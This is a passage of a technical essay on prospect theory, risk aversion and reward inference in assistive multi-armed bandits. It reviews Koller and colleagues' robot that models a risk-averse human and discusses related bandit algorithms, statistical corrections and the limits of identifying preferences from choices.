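$$\pi_i=\begin{cases}w^{+}(P(X\ge x_i))-w^{+}(P(X>x_i)) & \text{if } x_i\ge 0,\\ w^{-}(P(X\le x_i))-w^{-}(P(X<x_i)) & \text{if } x_i<0,\end{cases}\qquad V=\sum_i \pi_i\,v(x_i).$$

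Distorting each probability on its own gives absurd results. In a lottery with ten equally likely prizes from $90 to $99, each 10 per cent chance would count as nearly 19 per cent. The weights would add up to 1.86, so the lottery would look better than a certain $100, although every prize is smaller. The 1979 theory had to assume that people notice and discard such options beforehand. Under the cumulative rule, the weights of a gamble without losses always add up to 1. The weights of a gamble that mixes gains and losses may not, so Kwon and colleagues rescale them to add up to 1, a step that is not part of the 1992 theory.

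With the 1992 medians, the sure $100 has a perceived value of 100^0.88, or about 57.5. The $130 prize has a perceived value of 72.5, and its probability of 0.8 is weighted as 0.607, so the gamble is worth about 44.0, the same as a sure $74. The preference for the sure $100 comes mostly from the probability weights. If the person perceived the probability correctly and only the value function were curved, the gamble would have a slightly higher perceived value than the sure $100, 58.0 compared with 57.5.

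CPT does not replace noise. Kwon and colleagues put the perceived values into the Boltzmann formula in place of the expected rewards, so people still err at random, but around a distorted ranking. The predicted share of people who take the sure $100 is then:

| θ | Using expected dollars | Using CPT values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 45% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 94% |
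| 0.5 | 12% | over 99% |

A given θ does not represent the same amount of noise in both columns, because dollars and perceived values are different units. Even so, the middle column never exceeds 50 per cent, and the right-hand column never falls below it.

### Caution and long shots

A simpler way to produce risk aversion is to leave the probabilities unchanged and curve the value function more. An α below about 0.85 would make the sure $100 the preferred option. This is the older expected-utility account, which has one parameter for gains instead of CPT's two.

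In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts, and worked out what sum each gamble was worth to them. The median student valued a 95 per cent chance of $100 at only $78, but a 5 per cent chance of $100 at $14, nearly three times its average payoff. A concave value function can explain the first figure but not the second, because it never makes a gamble worth more than its average payoff.

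The pattern reversed for losses. The students mostly gambled to avoid a likely loss and mostly paid to remove an unlikely one. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies. A robot therefore can't correct for risk aversion by adding a fixed bonus to every gamble, because the same person may overvalue one gamble and undervalue another. To make the correction, the robot needs the odds and outcomes of each arm.

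The experiment also shows why a realistic model needs noise as well as distortion. When students valued the same gamble in two sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55. The median answers describe the group fairly well but describe individual students poorly.

CPT predicts that the lunch owner will ask for the safe kitchen, too. With the 1992 medians and a reference point of 0, the safe kitchen's certain 5-point lunch has a perceived value of 4.1. The risky kitchen's even chance of 12 points or nothing has a perceived value of 3.7, although it averages 6 points. None of the lunches counts as a loss here. If the owner instead measures the same meals, at the same odds, against the usual 5-point lunch, an inedible meal becomes a loss of 5 and an excellent one a gain of 7. The safe kitchen is then worth 0 and the risky one about −1.9, so the preference for safety is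 much stronger. A robot that knew all five parameters but not the reference point could still misjudge how averse the owner is to the risky kitchen.

### Wrong predictions and wrong rewards

How the noise model fails depends on what the robot already knows. A robot that knows the rewards will predict that people take the $130 gamble when they actually take the $100, and this error is easy to see. Kwon and colleagues study robots of this kind, which have to anticipate what a driver or a co-worker will do and can get in the way if they guess wrong.

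An assistive robot that doesn't know the rewards has a more awkward problem, because it can fit the choices perfectly by inferring the wrong rewards. Take the owner who feels an inedible meal as a loss of 4 points and so asks for the safe lunch 73 per cent of the time. A robot that assumes undistorted Boltzmann choices with θ = 1 solves

$$R(\text{safe})-R(\text{risky})=\ln\frac{0.73}{0.27}\approx 1.$$

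The assistant concludes that the safe kitchen is better by one point, when it is worse by one point. Its model now predicts that the owner will choose the safe kitchen 73 per cent of the time, which exactly matches the owner's behaviour, so the mistake can't be detected from the owner's choices.

The mistake can spread to choices that involve no risk. Suppose the robot knows that the safe lunch is worth 5 points and that the second kitchen's meals are inedible, worth 0, half the time. To bring that kitchen's average down to 4, the robot has to value an excellent meal at 8 points instead of 12. If a third kitchen then offered a guaranteed 9-point meal, the robot would choose it over a guaranteed excellent one, even though the owner would prefer the excellent meal.

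Koller and colleagues object that robots built on noise models would only replicate the bias, but in this case the robot also increases the loss it causes. Without the robot, the owner orders from the better kitchen at 27 of 100 lunches and loses 73 points. The robot treats those 27 orders as random errors, orders from the safe kitchen every time, and loses 100 points.

### A simulated human who learns and misjudges risk

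The $100 gamble comes with its odds stated, and people face it once. In a bandit, the person has to learn the odds from experience and keeps choosing while doing so. Koller and colleagues therefore built a simulated human that they call risk-averse biased UCB. It makes each proposal in four steps:

1. For each arm, it keeps a record of which payoffs have occurred and how often.
2. It uses those frequencies as probabilities and computes the arm's perceived value with CPT.
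3. It adds an exploration bonus, as the standard UCB rule does.
4. It picks an arm at random, with Boltzmann probabilities based on the resulting scores.

Write p̂_k for the observed payoff frequencies of arm k and b_k for its exploration bonus. Then

$$s_k(t)=V\bigl(\hat p_k(t)\bigr)+b_k(t),\qquad P(h_t=k)=\frac{\exp(\theta\,s_k(t))}{\sum_j\exp(\theta\,s_j(t))}.$$

This human combines inexperience, distorted perception and random error. The record itself is accurate, and the distortion enters only when the human evaluates it.

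Ordinary UCB needs only each arm's average reward, but this human needs to know how often each arm gave each reward, because two arms with the same average can have very different perceived values. If α, β, γ, δ and λ were all 1, the perceived value would equal the average and the human would be a noisy version of UCB.

Koller and colleagues set α, β, γ and δ to 0.5, λ to 2 and θ to 1. With these values and a reference point of 0, the safe lunch has a perceived value of 2.24, and the risky kitchen has a perceived value of 1.22 once the human has learned its odds. If the human has tried both equally often, the bonuses cancel and the human asks for the safe lunch 73 per cent of the time.

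The exploration bonus changes this only temporarily. The textbook UCB bonus is √(2 ln t / n_k), where n_k is the number of times arm k has been pulled. After 100 lunches, 80 of them from the safe kitchen, it would add 0.34 to the safe kitchen's score and 0.68 to the other's, lowering the chance of a request for the safe lunch to 66 per cent. After 10,000 lunches the bonuses are close to zero, and the human again requests the safe lunch about 73 per cent of the time, even though it comes from the worse kitchen.

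These parameters describe someone far more averse to risk than the median student of 1992. One way to see this is to ask how often the second kitchen would have to serve an excellent meal before each person rated it as highly as the safe one:

| Person | Excellent meals needed |
|---|---|
| Goes by the average | 42% |
| 1992 median parameters | 58% |
| Koller and colleagues' parameters | 93% |

A record of nine excellent meals and one inedible one averages 10.8 points, more than twice the value of the safe lunch. But the simulated human gives that record a perceived value of 2.05, below the safe lunch's 2.24, because the weighting function is steepest near certainty, so the first failure lowers the perceived value the most. The setting is useful for testing whether a robot can correct a strong bias. It is much less useful for estimating how much ordinary people would gain from the correction.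 Whether CPT describes people who learn the odds by experience at all is a separate question.

### Risk as a bias and risk as a goal

Many bandit algorithms avoid risk on purpose, and their behaviour can look just like this simulated human's. Koller and colleagues distinguish the two by their goals. Their simulated human aims only for the highest return, and Koller's doctoral thesis, *Enabling Joint Attention in Human-Robot Interaction Through Gaze* (2023), calls its behaviour a "systematic irrational bias". The designers of risk-averse algorithms accept a lower average return in exchange for fewer bad outcomes.

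Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan (2022), in *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits*, give the example of travelling to an important meeting, for which a slightly slower but more predictable route may be the better choice. Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013), in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, make a similar case for a medical treatment that works a little less well on average but more consistently across patients. They score each arm by its variance minus ρ times its mean, and the best arm is the one with the lowest score:

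$$\mathrm{MV}_k=\sigma_k^2-\rho\,\mu_k.$$

The parameter ρ is the tolerance for risk. At ρ = 0 only the variance counts, and as ρ grows the problem approaches the ordinary bandit problem. The safe kitchen has a mean of 5 and no variance, while the risky one has a mean of 6 and a variance of 36. For any ρ below 36, the safe kitchen is the better choice and every visit to the risky one adds regret.

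Sani and colleagues' algorithm resembles UCB. It subtracts a confidence margin from each arm's estimated score and pulls the arm with the lowest result. But switching between arms can also add variation, which they count as part of the regret. Suppose one kitchen's lunches are always worth 5 points and another's are always worth 9, and the planner cares only about variance. Both kitchens have zero variance, so the algorithm keeps alternating between them, and the owner's lunches have a variance of 4 however long this goes on. This problem doesn't arise for Koller and colleagues' human, which distorts its view of each arm separately and doesn't penalize variation between arms.

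Another common measure is conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes up to some chosen share. *Exploration vs Exploitation vs Safety* (Galichet, Sebag and Teytaud, 2014) ranks arms by this measure to limit the exploration of risky ones, with energy management as the intended application. If the share is the worst 75 per cent of meals, the risky kitchen averages 4 points and ranks below the safe one. At 90 per cent, it averages 5.3 and ranks above it. As the share shrinks towards zero, the rule becomes to choose the arm whose worst outcome is best. *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* (2026) extends Thompson sampling to goals of this type.

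*Weighted bandits* (Gopalan, Prashanth and colleagues, 2016) is the closest work to Koller and colleagues' mathematically, but its aim differs the most because it treats the distorted value as the thing to optimise. It uses the 1992 weighting function with the same γ of 0.61. In one of its tests, the first arm costs $50 with probability 0.1 and the second always costs $7. The first arm is cheaper on average, at $5, but its cost under distorted probabilities is about $9.30 (the paper prints $10.55, which gives the same ranking), so the second arm is the correct choice. Ordinary UCB settles on the first arm, and its regret, measured in distorted costs, grows linearly with the number of rounds. By Koller and colleagues' standard, UCB's choice is correct and a person who pays the certain $7 is biased.

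Gopalan and colleagues use the example of a navigation app that should suit the traveller. In a traffic simulation on a small grid of roads, their algorithm for larger problems recommended a detour with an average delay of 57.9, while the undistorted version found a route with a delay of 51.7. They attribute the choice of detour to its more variable delay, since the weighting function exaggerates the small chance of an unusually quick trip. An assistive robot that minimized average delay would try to dissuade the traveller from taking this detour.

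Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, also optimise the CPT value, but for tasks in which actions change the situation. They note that variance and conditional value at risk are special cases of the CPT value if the weighting functions can have jumps. So we can't tell from the formula alone whether someone is making a mistake or pursuing a goal.

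They also apply CPT to the total reward of a whole sequence of actions, whereas Koller and colleagues' simulated human applies it to each lunch separately. Over 300 lunches, the safe kitchen yields 1,500 points and the risky one about 1,800, with about a 0.2 per cent chance of falling short of 1,500. Someone who judged the total would choose the risky kitchen even with Koller and colleagues' extreme parameters. The simulated human's preference for the safe kitchen therefore depends on judging each lunch separately.

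## How the robot infers rewards and removes the bias

Koller and colleagues know exactly how their simulated risk-averse human turns payoffs into proposals. Their robot uses this knowledge to infer which payoffs would have led to the proposals it has seen, then ranks the arms by their ordinary average payoffs.

The robot needs this extra step because repeating a biased human's choices also repeats the bias. With an unbiased learner, the step would be unnecessary. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves that an observer who repeats the learner's previous choice does almost as well as the learner, losing at most about one extra round's reward in total.

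Koller and colleagues' method also offers one way to build human learning into an algorithm, which the 2019 paper left as an open question, as Chan noted in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* (2026). Each step of the method is explicit, and the robot needs no training.

### Outcomes without their values

In Chan and colleagues' model, the robot sees only which arms the human proposes and which arms the robot itself pulls. Koller and colleagues also let the robot see the reward class of each pull, a label for the kind of outcome that occurred. The label doesn't include the size of the payoff, which only the human experiences. For example, a household robot can usually tell that a plate came back empty or that a glass broke, but not how much either matters to its owner.

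The robot can learn each arm's odds by counting outcomes, so it only has to infer the value of each outcome class. These values are the same for every arm. If kitchens serve meals that are excellent, decent or inedible, the robot has three values to infer, no matter how many kitchens there are. The labels do have to match what the owner cares about. If the robot labels two meals excellent but the owner likes one far more than the other, no single value for that class will explain the owner's requests.

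*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a robot may learn little about bias without such labels. Its theorem concerns a person who plays a bandit by Thompson sampling and misperceives some of the rewards, which are either successes or failures. Suppose the person registers only half of the successes. Two arms that succeed 80 and 40 per cent of the time then seem to succeed 40 and 20 per cent of the time. An unbiased person playing arms that really had those lower rates would be just as likely to make any given sequence of choices. An observer who sees only the choices therefore cannot tell the two people apart, however long the game lasts.

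An observer who also saw the successes and failures would know that the first arm succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which rules out the unbiased person. The bias that Biechy and colleagues study distorts single rewards, while CPT distorts how a person evaluates a whole record, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to Koller and colleagues' human. But the same ambiguity is a risk for any robot that knows neither the odds nor the bias.

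Koller and colleagues also change the order of moves. In the 2019 version, the robot receives the human's proposal before it acts. In the 2021 algorithm as printed, the robot picks an arm before reading the human's proposal for that round, so the proposal can influence only later pulls. This delay should make little difference over hundreds of rounds.

### The algorithm step by step

Koller and colleagues give the robot the human's CPT parameters in advance, because the robot cannot separate the curvature of the value function from the size of the payoffs using choices alone. The unknown value of reward class c is x_c, and its subjective value to the human is u_c = v(x_c). In each round, the robot does the following.

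1. **It updates the outcome frequencies.** If arm k has produced class c on n_{k,c} of its n_k pulls, the observed frequency is p̂_{k,c} = n_{k,c}/n_k. The human has watched the same pulls, so the two have identical records.
2. **It distorts the frequencies as the human would.** Putting them through the CPT weighting functions gives a decision weight π_{k,c} for each class. The human's perceived value for the arm is then V_k = Σ_c π_{k,c} u_c, in which only the u_c are unknown.
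3. **It fits the perceived class values.** The robot searches for the u_c that best explain the human's past proposals.
4. **It inverts the value function.** This turns each perceived value back into an estimated payoff.
5. **It pulls the best arm.** The robot averages the estimated payoffs using the true frequencies, without the CPT weights, and pulls the arm with the highest average.
6. **It records the round.** The human's new proposal and the outcome class go into the history for the next fit.

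The inversion and the choice of arm are

$$\hat x_c=\begin{cases}\hat u_c^{\,1/\alpha} & \text{if } \hat u_c\ge 0,\\ -\left(-\hat u_c/\lambda\right)^{1/\beta} & \text{if } \hat u_c<0,\end{cases}\qquad a_t=\arg\max_k\sum_c \hat p_{k,c}\,\hat x_c .$$

The third step is the hard one. A proposal made in round 10 reflects what the human had seen by round 10, so a good fit has to compare it with the record as it stood then. One standard way to score a candidate set of values is by likelihood, the probability that a person with those values would have made the observed proposals. With Boltzmann noise, its logarithm is

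$$\ell(u)=\sum_{\tau<t}\left[\theta\,V_{h_\tau}(\tau)-\ln\sum_j \exp\bigl(\theta\,V_j(\tau)\bigr)\right].$$

Koller and colleagues search with Powell's method, which starts from a guess, improves the fit along one direction at a time, and combines the steps that helped into new directions. It needs no derivatives, which helps because CPT weights depend on how the outcomes rank. When two class values cross during the search, their weights change abruptly and the score has a kink. However, Powell's method finds a local optimum, so the answer can depend on the initial guess, especially when many sets of values explain the proposals about equally well.

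The inversion also magnifies errors. With α = 0.5, the estimated payoff of a gain is the square of its perceived value, so a 10 per cent overestimate of the perceived value becomes a 21 per cent overestimate of the payoff.

In the last two steps before the record, the robot removes the bias by leaving out the curved value function and the distorted weights, which it had included to understand the human. If the human's parameters are right and the fit is good, the robot is left with the ordinary average that regret measures.

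### A sure 4 against a chance of 10

Consider two arms. The safe one always pays 4. The risky one pays 10 half the time and otherwise nothing, so it averages 5 and is the better arm. The human has α = γ = 0.5, and everyone knows that nothing is worth 0. Under CPT, the human perceives the safe arm as worth

$$V_{\text{safe}}=\sqrt{4}=2,$$

and, since an even chance has a decision weight of about 0.354, perceives the risky arm as worth

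$$V_{\text{risky}}=0.354\times\sqrt{10}\approx 1.12 .$$

Ignore random error and exploration for the moment. The human then picks the safe arm.

The robot knows neither the safe payoff s nor the large risky payoff L. Multiplying both by the same number would not change the human's preference, so the robot can learn only about the ratio L/s from the human's choice. The risky arm has the higher average if this ratio is above 2, and the true ratio is 2.5.

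A robot that allows only for noise in the human's choices interprets the choice of the safe arm as L/2 < s. It concludes that L/s is below 2 and that the safe arm is better, so it copies the human's bias. A robot that uses CPT interprets the same choice as 0.354√L < √s, which means only that L/s is below 8. This robot avoids the mistake, but it cannot yet tell which arm is better.

To find it, the robot needs to see the human choose under different records. As the observed frequency of the large payoff rises, the risky arm looks better to the human, and at a frequency of about 0.93 it overtakes the safe one. Each choice on either side of that point sets a limit on the ratio:

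| Risky arm's record | Human picks | L/s for a CPT robot | L/s for a noise-only robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 large payoff in 2 | safe | below 8.0 | below 2.0 |
| 3 in 4 | safe | below 4.6 | below 1.33 |
| 12 in 13 | safe | below 2.55 | below 1.083 |
| 13 in 14 | risky | above 2.47 | above 1.077 |

With the last two choices, the CPT robot estimates the ratio at 2.5 and can work out that the risky arm is better at even odds. The same two choices give the noise-only robot an equally precise but wrong estimate, which is worse than the one it had before. It puts L at 1.08 times s, or about 4.3 when the safe payoff is 4, and so values the risky arm at a little over half the safe one.

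### The simulation

The paper first appeared in the workshop proceedings *The Road to a successful HRI* (Rossi, van Maris and colleagues, 2021). A six-page conference version, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies with a Robot Assistant in Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021), followed that summer. The workshop paper's short evaluation uses two arms, one safer than the other, and compares games where the riskier arm has the higher average reward with games where the safer arm does. For each condition, Koller and colleagues ran 300 games of 300 rounds.

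Three players took part: the standard UCB algorithm, which sees the rewards and perceives them correctly; the risk-averse human alone; and the human with the robot. The human had the strong bias and the random error described above, and the robot had the human's true parameters. The average total returns were:

| Better arm | UCB alone | Human alone | Human with robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 100.44 | 81.98 | 84.12 |
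| Safe | 155.94 | 161.41 | 159.18 |

When the risky arm was better, the human earned 18.46 less than UCB, and the robot recovered 2.14 of this, or about 12 per cent. Most of the shortfall therefore remained in the simulation, even though the robot had the correct model and parameters, which a real robot is unlikely to have. According to the abstract, however, robots with knowledge of the human model "eliminate the bias". UCB is a demanding standard, because it observes every reward while the robot observes none.

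When the safe arm was better, the human's bias helped by keeping the human away from an arm that UCB spent rounds exploring. The human finished 5.47 ahead of UCB, but the robot reduced that lead by 2.23, or about two fifths. Averaged over the two cases, the robot made almost no difference. Whether it is worth having would then depend on how often the bias hurts, which can't be determined from two hand-picked bandits. They are also weak evidence for the abstract's suggestion that the method can handle arbitrary reward functions.

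Some of the published statistics also need correcting. Koller and colleagues use an analysis of variance to test whether the three players' averages differ, then compare the players in pairs with Tukey's test, which allows for the number of comparisons. A separate recalculation from the paper's results table reproduces their F values, but not the p-values of 0.058, 0.033 and 0.90 that they give for three of the pairwise comparisons.

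In the table, the corresponding differences are about 2.5, 6.1 and 3.6 times their standard errors. With 300 games per player, Tukey's test should give p-values of about 0.03, far below 0.001, and about 0.001. The p-value of 0.90 is the hardest to explain, because it would mean that two averages were almost indistinguishable. Since the F values match, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the pairwise test or in copying its output. On the recalculated values, all three differences are too large to attribute to chance. The weakness of the result is that the gain is small, and more games would not make it larger.

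### Why the gain is small

The algorithm's design suggests several reasons, though the simulation doesn't separate them. One is that the robot fits a model of the human that, as printed, leaves out the human's exploration bonus, so the robot takes a request made out of curiosity as a sign that the human values the arm.

In the example with payoffs of 4 and 10, suppose the robot has pulled the safe arm 80 times and the risky one 20 times, with half of the risky pulls paying off. The textbook bonus then adds 0.34 more to the risky arm's score than to the safe arm's. With noise now at θ = 1, the human asks for the safe arm 63 per cent of the time instead of 71. A robot that knows the safe payoff is 4 but ignores the bonus would attribute the extra requests for the risky arm to a larger payoff, and estimate that payoff at 17 instead of 10.

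Here the error happens to favour the better arm. But if the large payoff were 6, the risky arm would average only 3, and the same error would lead the robot to estimate the payoff at about 11.6, value the arm at 5.8, and choose it over the safe arm's 4. This kind of error could help explain why the robot did harm when the safe arm was better. The error would shrink as the bonuses faded, but they would not disappear within 300 rounds.

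The robot could include the bonus without new information, because the bonus depends only on the round number and how often the robot has pulled each arm. Petriconi and colleagues use a similar fact to decode learners that choose at random in proportion to their beliefs. If rewards follow a bell curve with a known spread, such a learner's uncertainty about an arm depends on the number of pulls and not on the rewards. An observer can therefore calculate the uncertainty from the pulls and use it to convert choice probabilities into the gaps the learner perceives between arms. The observer recovers these gaps exactly if it knows the probabilities and the learner's rule exactly.

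When the learner follows UCB, the observer infers rewards mainly from the bonus. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* looks for the last round in which the learner tried a worse arm before returning to its favourite. In that round, the worse arm's average plus its bonus was just high enough for the learner to choose it, but soon afterwards it was just too low. The gap between the two arms' averages must therefore be close to the difference between their bonuses, which the observer can calculate.

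In the example, the perceived gap is 2 − 1.12 = 0.88. A human who made no random errors would return to the risky arm whenever its bonus exceeded the other arm's by more than 0.88, and would have tried it only six or seven times by round 100. A robot could infer a perceived gap of about 0.88 from the timing of those returns, but if it fitted a model without the bonus, it could learn only that the gap is positive.

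This method's error shrinks slowly because it is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the learner pulls the worse arm, and a good learner rarely pulls that arm. For ordinary UCB, going from 300 rounds to 3,000 would reduce the error by only about a sixth. The estimator also assumes that the learner always takes the arm with the highest score, whereas Koller and colleagues' human uses its scores but chooses partly at random. The 2021 paper leaves learners that randomise their choices as an open problem.

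#### No exploration and few useful switches

The robot also doesn't explore to gather information. It always pulls the arm that its current estimates favour, unlike the robot in Chan and colleagues' Proposition 2, which reserves some rounds for exploration. If an early fit favours the safe arm, the robot pulls it every round, so the risky arm's record stops changing and the human keeps choosing based on the same evidence. With more requests, the robot can estimate more precisely how often the human prefers the safe arm under that one record, but it learns little else.

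That frequency isn't enough to identify the better arm. In the example without bonuses, the human asks for the safe arm 71 per cent of the time once the risky arm has paid off on half its pulls. Payoffs of 4 and 10 produce this figure, but so do payoffs of about 2.5 and 4, for which the safe arm is better. The robot would need a second record to tell these pairs apart. If the risky arm had paid off on two thirds of its pulls, the human with payoffs of 4 and 10 would ask for the safe arm 66 per cent of the time, and the robot could work out both payoffs from the two frequencies.

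But distinguishing 66 per cent from 71 per cent takes about 800 requests under each record, and a whole game has only 300 rounds. The records also change with every pull early on, so each one lasts only a few requests. Later they settle near the true odds and vary little. Exploration would give the robot more outcomes, but it would also make the risky arm's record converge on one half.

Without noise, single choices would be more informative, but the decisive ones would hardly ever occur. To prove that the risky arm is better, the robot must see the human choose it when its record is good enough to tempt the human but not so good that a small L would explain the choice. In the example, this means a record between 13 successes in 14 pulls and 24 in 25. The chance that an arm with even odds fails at most once in its first 14 pulls is about 1 in 1,100. In nearly every game, the human will prefer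 the risky arm while its record is perfect and abandon it at or soon after the first failure. From this the robot can infer that L is larger than s and, if the first failure comes on the second pull, smaller than 8s, but it can't infer which arm is better.

More arms would help the robot because all arms share the same class values. For example, a third arm might pay 10 with a probability of 0.95. Once its odds are clear, the human perceives it as worth 2.15 and prefers it to the safe arm. If the human chose without noise, this one preference would show that L is more than 2.17 times s, so the original risky arm must also be better than the safe one. The robot can therefore learn about the original risky arm from a choice between the other two, but only because the robot sees the reward classes. At θ = 1 the preference is weak, about 54 to 46, so the robot would need several hundred requests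 to be confident of it. Koller and colleagues' simulation had two arms, which gave the robot little opportunity to learn this way.

### The missing comparison

Koller and colleagues compare their robot only with no robot. They do not test one that assumes the human is merely noisy, although they argue that such a robot would copy the human's bias. When the safe arm was better, that robot might well have performed best, because it would have seen the human propose the safe arm most often and pulled it every time, removing the human's random errors. When the safe arm was worse, pulling it every time would probably have made the robot do worse than the human alone. The simulation therefore shows what the CPT robot adds to an unaided human, but not what modelling the bias contributes.

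A useful and still simpler control would have been a robot that follows the human's proposals but occasionally picks the arm by coin toss. If the human chooses the safe arm more than half the time, whether or not that arm is better, the coin tosses will raise the return when the risky arm is better and lower it when the safe arm is better. The published results show the same pattern. The CPT robot may have inferred something real about the payoffs, but it could also have produced this pattern by merely weakening the human's preference for the safe arm.

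*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. In it, a simulated robot moves among pedestrians and chooses between seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. An action's outcome varies because pedestrians react unpredictably, so the paper simulates each action 50 times and records five features of each run: the robot's progress, its smoothness, its distance from people, how far people had to move aside, and any collisions. A simulated user then compares pairs of actions, and the robot learns how much weight the user gives each feature.

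One learner assumed that the user followed expected utility, with random error. The other assumed cumulative prospect theory (CPT), also with random error, and estimated the CPT parameters together with the weights by maximum likelihood. For users who followed CPT, the CPT learner's regret fell steadily as it saw more comparisons, while the other learner's regret stayed higher. For users who followed expected utility, the CPT learner had the higher regret, because its extra parameters only made learning less efficient.

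This held even though the users were much less biased than Koller and colleagues' human. One type had the 1992 median parameters. The other, which Tung and colleagues call strong, had α = 0.8, γ = 0.5 and a different weighting formula. Under that formula an even chance counts as 43 per cent, compared with 35 per cent under the 1992 formula with the same γ. The results come from five random seeds, and Tung and colleagues describe them as preliminary.

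The task was also easier than an assistive bandit in two important ways. The users did not have to learn the odds, so their choices did not include an exploration bonus. The robot also saw comparisons across many scenes with different odds, a variety that a two-armed bandit lacks.

Tung and colleagues' robot also didn't try to correct anyone. They define regret as the difference in value between the action the true user model would choose and the one the learned model chooses, so a learner scores well by reproducing the user's caution. Their experiment supports the first half of Koller and colleagues' method, in which the robot uses CPT to explain what people choose. It doesn't test the second half, in which the robot ignores the user's caution and acts on the average.

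## What the human's choices can and cannot reveal

Simple algebra shows why Koller and colleagues have to tell their robot the curvature of the human's value function, α.

In their model, a gain of x_c affects the human's decision only through its perceived value, u_c = x_c^α. Suppose a robot assumes a different curvature, α′, and replaces each payoff x_c with x_c^(α/α′). The perceived values stay the same:

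$$\left(x_c^{\alpha/\alpha'}\right)^{\alpha'}=x_c^{\alpha}=u_c .$$

The outcomes also keep their order, so the decision weights don't change, and the exploration bonus depends only on the round and the number of pulls. Every possible sequence of proposals therefore has the same probability under both explanations, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

Take the arms from the earlier example, a sure 4 and an even chance of 10. With α = 0.5, the human perceives the two payoffs as 2 and 3.16. A robot could infer these perceived values perfectly and still reach opposite conclusions about the arms:

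| Assumed α | Safe payoff | Large risky payoff | Risky arm's average | Better arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 10 | 5 | risky |
| 0.88 | 2.20 | 3.70 | 1.85 | safe |
| 1 | 2 | 3.16 | 1.58 | safe |

The better arm changes at an α of about 0.66. A robot that used the 1992 median of 0.88 for this person would choose the safe arm and lose a point per round. If the person's α were 1, a robot that assumed 0.5 would override a correct preference and lose 0.42 points per round. Both robots would predict the person's requests equally well, so the requests would not reveal either mistake.

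Losses have the same problem, and λ is also unknown. If the person perceives a broken glass as −4 and β is 1, the true loss is 4 when λ is 1 and 2 when λ is 2.

### Recovering the probability weights

The robot can recover the probability weighting more easily, because it sees how often each outcome occurs. Let p be the share of the risky arm's pulls that have produced the large payoff, and let ℓ(p) be the log-odds that the human asks for the safe arm, after subtracting the effect of the exploration bonuses. Then

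$$\ell(p)=\theta\,\bigl(u_{\text{safe}}-w(p)\,u_{\text{large}}\bigr).$$

The weighting function always gives impossible outcomes a weight of 0 and certain ones a weight of 1. The robot can use those two points as anchors:

$$w(p)=\frac{\ell(0)-\ell(p)}{\ell(0)-\ell(1)} .$$

In the example, with θ = 1, the human asks for the safe arm 88 per cent of the time if the risky arm has never paid, 71 per cent if it has paid half the time, and 24 per cent if it has always paid. The log-odds are 2, 0.88 and −1.16. They fall by 1.12 between the first case and the second, and by 3.16 between the first and the third, so the human gives an even chance a weight of 1.12/3.16, or about 0.35. The noise level and both perceived values cancel in this calculation. Under the 1992 formula, a weight of 0.35 means γ = 0.5.

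This result assumes unlimited data, and a real bandit rarely provides enough requests under any one record. The calculation also depends on how often the human makes each request. Koller and colleagues print an algorithm that looks for the values that mispredict the fewest past proposals. For any one record, that score depends only on which arm the fitted values favour, so it makes poor use of the difference between 71 and 88 per cent.

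Varying the odds can also show how far apart the outcomes are in value, while comparing single outcomes shows only their order. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of a choice between getting nothing and taking a gamble that wins some amount half the time and otherwise loses 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the win is above 10. But a person who compares single outcomes without error will rank the win above nothing, and nothing above the loss, whether the win is 5 or 50.

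In the example, those distances are between perceived values. The robot can learn that the large payoff feels 1.58 times as good as the safe one. This would be enough for a robot that maximised only perceived value, but Koller and colleagues' robot maximises the underlying payoffs.

### Any behaviour fits any reward

The confusion between curvature and payoff is a special case of a more general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An α of 0.5 with payoffs of 4 and 10 is one pair of planner and reward function, and an α of 1 with payoffs of 2 and 3.16 is another.

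"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows in its first theorem that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof chooses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the rewards are. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help. The paper also uses an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever a robot that doesn't know the reward function does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible regret for some reward function.

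Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and find that this doesn't solve the problem. For an owner who keeps ordering the safe lunch, three very simple explanations would be:

- The owner has no preferences at all and would make the same requests whatever the food was worth.
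- The owner cares only about making exactly these requests, and does so perfectly.
- The owner hates making exactly these requests, and always does the worst thing possible.

A short program can build each of these explanations from the behaviour itself, so each is almost as simple as any explanation of that behaviour can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward function barely changes the program's length, so the explanation that a person competently pursues a goal is about as simple as the one that they pursue the opposite goal and always fail. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help to tell them apart either.

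They also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than these three, partly because people disagree about what counts as rational. They cite a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people violate expected-utility theory because they are drawn to certainty. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments.

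This part of the case is weaker because human behaviour is complex, and a complex explanation could still be the shortest one that produces it. But the three bad explanations would be only slightly longer, so a preference for simplicity would give the robot little reason to reject them. In the two-armed example, that preference could even mislead the robot, because the simplest value function has no curvature (α = 1), and with α = 1 the robot chooses the wrong arm.

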